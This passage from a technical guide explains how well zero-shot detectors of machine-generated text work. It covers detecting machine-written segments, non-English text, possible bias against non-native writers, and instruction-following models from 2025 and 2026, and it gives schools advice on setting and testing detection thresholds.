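Before setting the threshold, a school should decide which kinds of help it permits. It can then apply that help to a few dozen human essays and score each essay before and after to measure the average change. If the change is large, the school should include the edited versions in the human texts it uses to set the threshold.

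### Looking for the machine-written part

Scoring one part of a document avoids the dilution, but the part is shorter. If the last 100 tokens of a 400-token essay came from a machine with a typical surplus, the whole essay scores about 1.1 on average, while those 100 tokens score 2.1 on their own, provided the detector keeps the earlier text as context. But the user rarely knows which part to score, and testing all four quarters of the essay, each at a false positive rate of 1%, raises the chance of at least one false flag to nearly 4%.

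*C-HAT-Bench* tested two systems built to find where the writer changes, after training both on such texts. They scored 0.28 and 0.29 on F1, which combines the share of true boundaries found with the share of reported boundaries that were right, and where 1 is perfect. A boundary counted as found if the system placed it within one sentence of its true position.

When a model had written only the last part of a text, neither method could reliably identify which paragraph a teacher should question. The first method, which scores each sentence and looks for jumps in the scores, reported more than four boundaries on average when there was only one. The second, which labels each token, found no boundary in 71% of the texts whose machine-written ending was short.

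### Languages other than English

A detector can work in any language that its surrogate models predict well. Bao and colleagues compared Fast-DetectGPT with classifiers trained on other material. Fast-DetectGPT was clearly better on German text and about as good on English news. It also beat DetectGPT in both languages.

Xu and colleagues tested English, German and Chinese, with 150 human texts in each language. The source models were mGPT, a multilingual model, for English and German, and Qwen1.5 7B for Chinese. The surrogates were GPT-J for English and German, and Yi-1.5 6B, which is strong in Chinese, for Chinese. Averaged over the white-box and black-box settings, Lastde++ scored 0.046 higher than Fast-DetectGPT on German and 0.052 higher on English. The Chinese texts were answers about food, history and economics from the website Zhihu. Both detectors worked well on them, with Lastde++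 slightly ahead.

Fast-DetectGPT did much worse on the Chinese texts in *C-HAT-Bench*. The next table shows the AUROC averaged over all the ways of producing the machine versions.

| Field | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde++ | SpecDetect++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.783 | 0.876 | 0.905 |
| Questions and answers | 0.655 | 0.788 | 0.836 |
| Encyclopedia | 0.604 | 0.761 | 0.841 |
| Literature | 0.602 | 0.685 | 0.682 |
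| News | 0.552 | 0.728 | 0.794 |

Several differences could explain the gap. Xu and colleagues tested plain continuations by one small open model, while much stronger models produced most of the versions in *C-HAT-Bench*, either from prompts or by revising text. Xu and colleagues also picked a surrogate that suits Chinese. *C-HAT-Bench* doesn't name the models that supplied the probabilities for Fast-DetectGPT, Lastde++ and SpecDetect++. If they were mainly English models, some of the poor results would be due to the surrogate, not the language.

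The age of the human texts could also affect these figures. The news articles date from 2005 to 2011 and the literary passages come from 102 modern works, so the human and machine texts may differ in period as well as authorship. If a detector responds to dated wording, the figures would overstate or understate its performance on current writing.

Someone checking Spanish essays should collect human-written Spanish essays, compare at least one surrogate model that handles Spanish well against the usual English ones, and set a separate threshold for Spanish. Scores from two languages aren't on the same scale, even when the same models produced them.

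### Writers whose first language isn't English

Detecting machine-generated text in German is a different problem from judging English written by a German speaker. Bao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues and warn that detectors based on language models may wrongly flag non-native English writers more often, but they did not test Fast-DetectGPT for this bias. Xu and colleagues mention the same research but test their detector on other languages, which doesn't show whether it has the bias.

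The high error rates in that research are strong evidence against relying on low perplexity to identify machine-generated text, because learners use common words and familiar constructions that are easy to predict. The evidence doesn't apply directly to detectors that compare a passage with alternatives, since subtracting the alternatives' scores from the passage's score removes some of the effect of a simple style.

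Even after the subtraction, the writing of a learner who falls back on a few safe phrases could still be more predictable than the model's samples. But grammatical errors and unusual word choices lower the score because the model assigns them low probability. The bias could therefore go in either direction, and it might differ between beginners and advanced learners.

Hans and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of this class of detector. Binoculars was equally accurate on essays by non-native English writers before and after grammar correction, which suggests that grammatical errors made little difference to it. The result is weaker evidence about simple vocabulary, since correcting grammar leaves most of a writer's vocabulary in place, and it doesn't cover Fast-DetectGPT with another pair of surrogates. The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT and Lastde++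 on much newer models but didn't examine non-native writers.

A school has to measure the rate of false flags on its own students' writing, which takes a lot of text. If the detector flags at most one of 100 essays by 100 different non-native writers, the school can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 4.7%.

Comparing average scores needs fewer essays. With 50 essays from each group and a standard deviation of 1 within each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.2. A shift of 0.5, which would raise a false positive rate of 1% to 3.4%, would usually be visible. Both groups' essays should answer the same assignments and have similar lengths, because a mismatch in either could produce a difference in scores by itself. If the groups differ, setting a separate threshold for each would equalize the error rates, but the school must know which writers belong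 to which group. Using the higher threshold for everyone avoids this, though the detector then misses more machine text.

### Recent models that follow instructions

Most of Fast-DetectGPT's high scores are on text from models released between 2019 and 2024. But when Liu and colleagues tested it on several versions each of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, it averaged only between 0.737 and 0.801. Results on models from 2025 and 2026 are often worse.

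Wang and colleagues used five open models of that generation, with between 7 and 119 billion parameters. They told each model to continue a text, write a story, explain a topic or answer a question in a set number of words. The detectors received the output but not the instruction. Fast-DetectGPT used the untuned Qwen3.5 2B for sampling and its instruction-tuned version for scoring. The table gives AUROC averaged over seven datasets. RelPPR is Wang and colleagues' own detector.

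| Source model | Likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde++ | RelPPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.693 | 0.420 | 0.406 | 0.837 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.803 | 0.693 | 0.476 | 0.897 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 0.848 | 0.712 | 0.558 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.723 | 0.601 | 0.440 | 0.856 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.871 |

Fast-DetectGPT was little better than guessing, and Lastde++ ranked human text as slightly more machine-like than machine text. The plain likelihood test, which Fast-DetectGPT was meant to improve on, did better than both for every source model.

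The instruction accounts for part of the failure, since Fast-DetectGPT did much better when OLMo 3.1 32B continued the same human openings without one. Wang and colleagues found that on most datasets the instruction left the passage's average surprise largely unchanged but lowered the surprise expected under the surrogates, so the score shrank. The exception was stories, where the passage's own surprise rose, which they attribute to instructions that lead to more varied plots.

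The results for entropy suggest why sampling hurt detection here. Flagging passages with low entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.812, higher than any other existing detector tested. Machine text could thus be distinguished because its contexts were predictable to the surrogates. Adding the entropy removes this difference, as it did on a smaller scale with ChatGPT's text in 2023. Lastde fell even further than the likelihood test, from 0.762 without sampling to 0.464 with it.

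### How much the surrogate explains

The Qwen surrogates account for much of Fast-DetectGPT's poor result. Wang and colleagues scored the OLMo 3.1 32B texts with nine surrogates, six of which appear here.

| Surrogate | Likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | RelPPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.887 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.746 | 0.456 | 0.826 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.728 | 0.230 | 0.804 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.772 | 0.625 | 0.835 |
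| Falcon3 7B | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.759 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.526 | 0.825 | 0.602 |

With Falcon 7B, the 2023 model that Binoculars uses by default, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.825 on the same passages, and the likelihood test dropped to near chance. With Gemma 4 31B, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.230, so a school using that surrogate would flag human essays more readily than machine ones. As in the tests on GPT-4 text, the old surrogate did better than the new ones. But this comparison covers only one source model, so it doesn't show that Falcon would make the detector work on text from the other four.

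RelPPR works from the entropy at each position, so it needs one forward pass and no samples. It finds every peak, meaning a position with higher entropy than both of its neighbours, and measures how far the peak rises above the dip that separates it from higher entropies. It adds up these heights and divides by the number of tokens, then by the average entropy. For the entropies 1, 3, 2, 4 and 1, the peak at 3 rises 1 above the dip beside it, and the peak at 4 rises 3 above the 1 at each end. The total of 4 divided by five tokens is 0.8, and dividing that by the average entropy of 2.2 gives 0.36. Wang and colleagues expect machine text to score higher because its uncertainty is concentrated at a few points where the text could branch.

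This detector's average of 0.871 is far above that of Fast-DetectGPT with the Qwen pair. When each detector uses its best surrogate, the lead on OLMo 3.1 32B is much smaller, 0.887 against 0.825. The detector did badly on short biomedical answers of about 33 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.563. Wang and colleagues warn that human writing full of technical terms resembles machine text on this measure. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.449 on the same answers, which are both short and technical, so the test can't separate the effects of length and vocabulary.

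### Where the 2026 results disagree

*C-HAT-Bench* reports more favourable results for Lastde++ and SpecDetect++. In one part of the benchmark, the six models generated new texts from increasingly detailed prompts.

| Prompt | Likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde++ | SpecDetect++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and length only | 0.758 | 0.727 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| Plus the key content | 0.730 | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.851 |
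| Plus a detailed outline | 0.694 | 0.600 | 0.752 | 0.806 |
| Plus a human text as a reference | 0.697 | 0.606 | 0.755 | 0.807 |

Both studies found that Fast-DetectGPT does poorly on text written to detailed instructions and that the likelihood test beats it. Their results differ for Lastde++, which scored 0.857 on texts from a simple Chinese prompt and 0.464 on instructed English text.

The Chinese texts were several times longer, but length alone can't explain the difference. Greater length moves an AUROC further from 0.5, so it wouldn't turn a score below 0.5 into one above it. The choice of surrogates could, given how much it changed Fast-DetectGPT's score on the OLMo texts. The two studies also differ in language, source models and prompts, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

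SpecDetect++ was the best of the sampling detectors in all 11 conditions of the benchmark, but sampling didn't help it. Plain SpecDetect, which needs no contrast samples, scored slightly higher in every condition, with 0.906 on texts from a simple prompt and 0.842 on those from a detailed outline. SpecDetect is known to rate longer texts as more human, but this would have had little effect here because the 512-token windows made most texts similar in length.

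Fast-DetectGPT's other results on fairly recent chatbots vary just as widely, from 0.936 on Gemini 2.5 Flash in Zhou and colleagues' tests to 0.600 in *FIBER*'s. These differences are too large for any published figure to replace a test on the chatbots, assignments and surrogates a user has.

Such a test should use the real assignments as prompts, including any outline or source material the students received. Having a chatbot continue the opening of a human essay is easier, but it would make the detector look better than it is. The user should also run the likelihood test and plain SpecDetect on the same texts. A sampling detector is worth using only if it can beat them, since both use the forward pass it already makes.

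A teacher knows the assignment, which the detectors in these studies were not given. Putting its text before the essay would give the models some of the context the chatbot had, and the program could still score only the essay's tokens. Wang and colleagues withheld the instructions throughout, so their results don't show whether this helps. A user who tries it has to put the assignment before the human essays too, since they answer the same assignment.

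A test also goes out of date when the chatbot changes. Using EvoBench, a collection of texts from successive versions of the same chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC differed between versions by as much as 0.07 for GPT-4o, 0.10 for Claude Sonnet and 0.11 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The user should record the exact version of each chatbot tested and repeat the test with new texts when the provider replaces that version. The threshold can stay the same as long as the human texts, surrogates and settings do, because only the detection rate depends on the chatbot.
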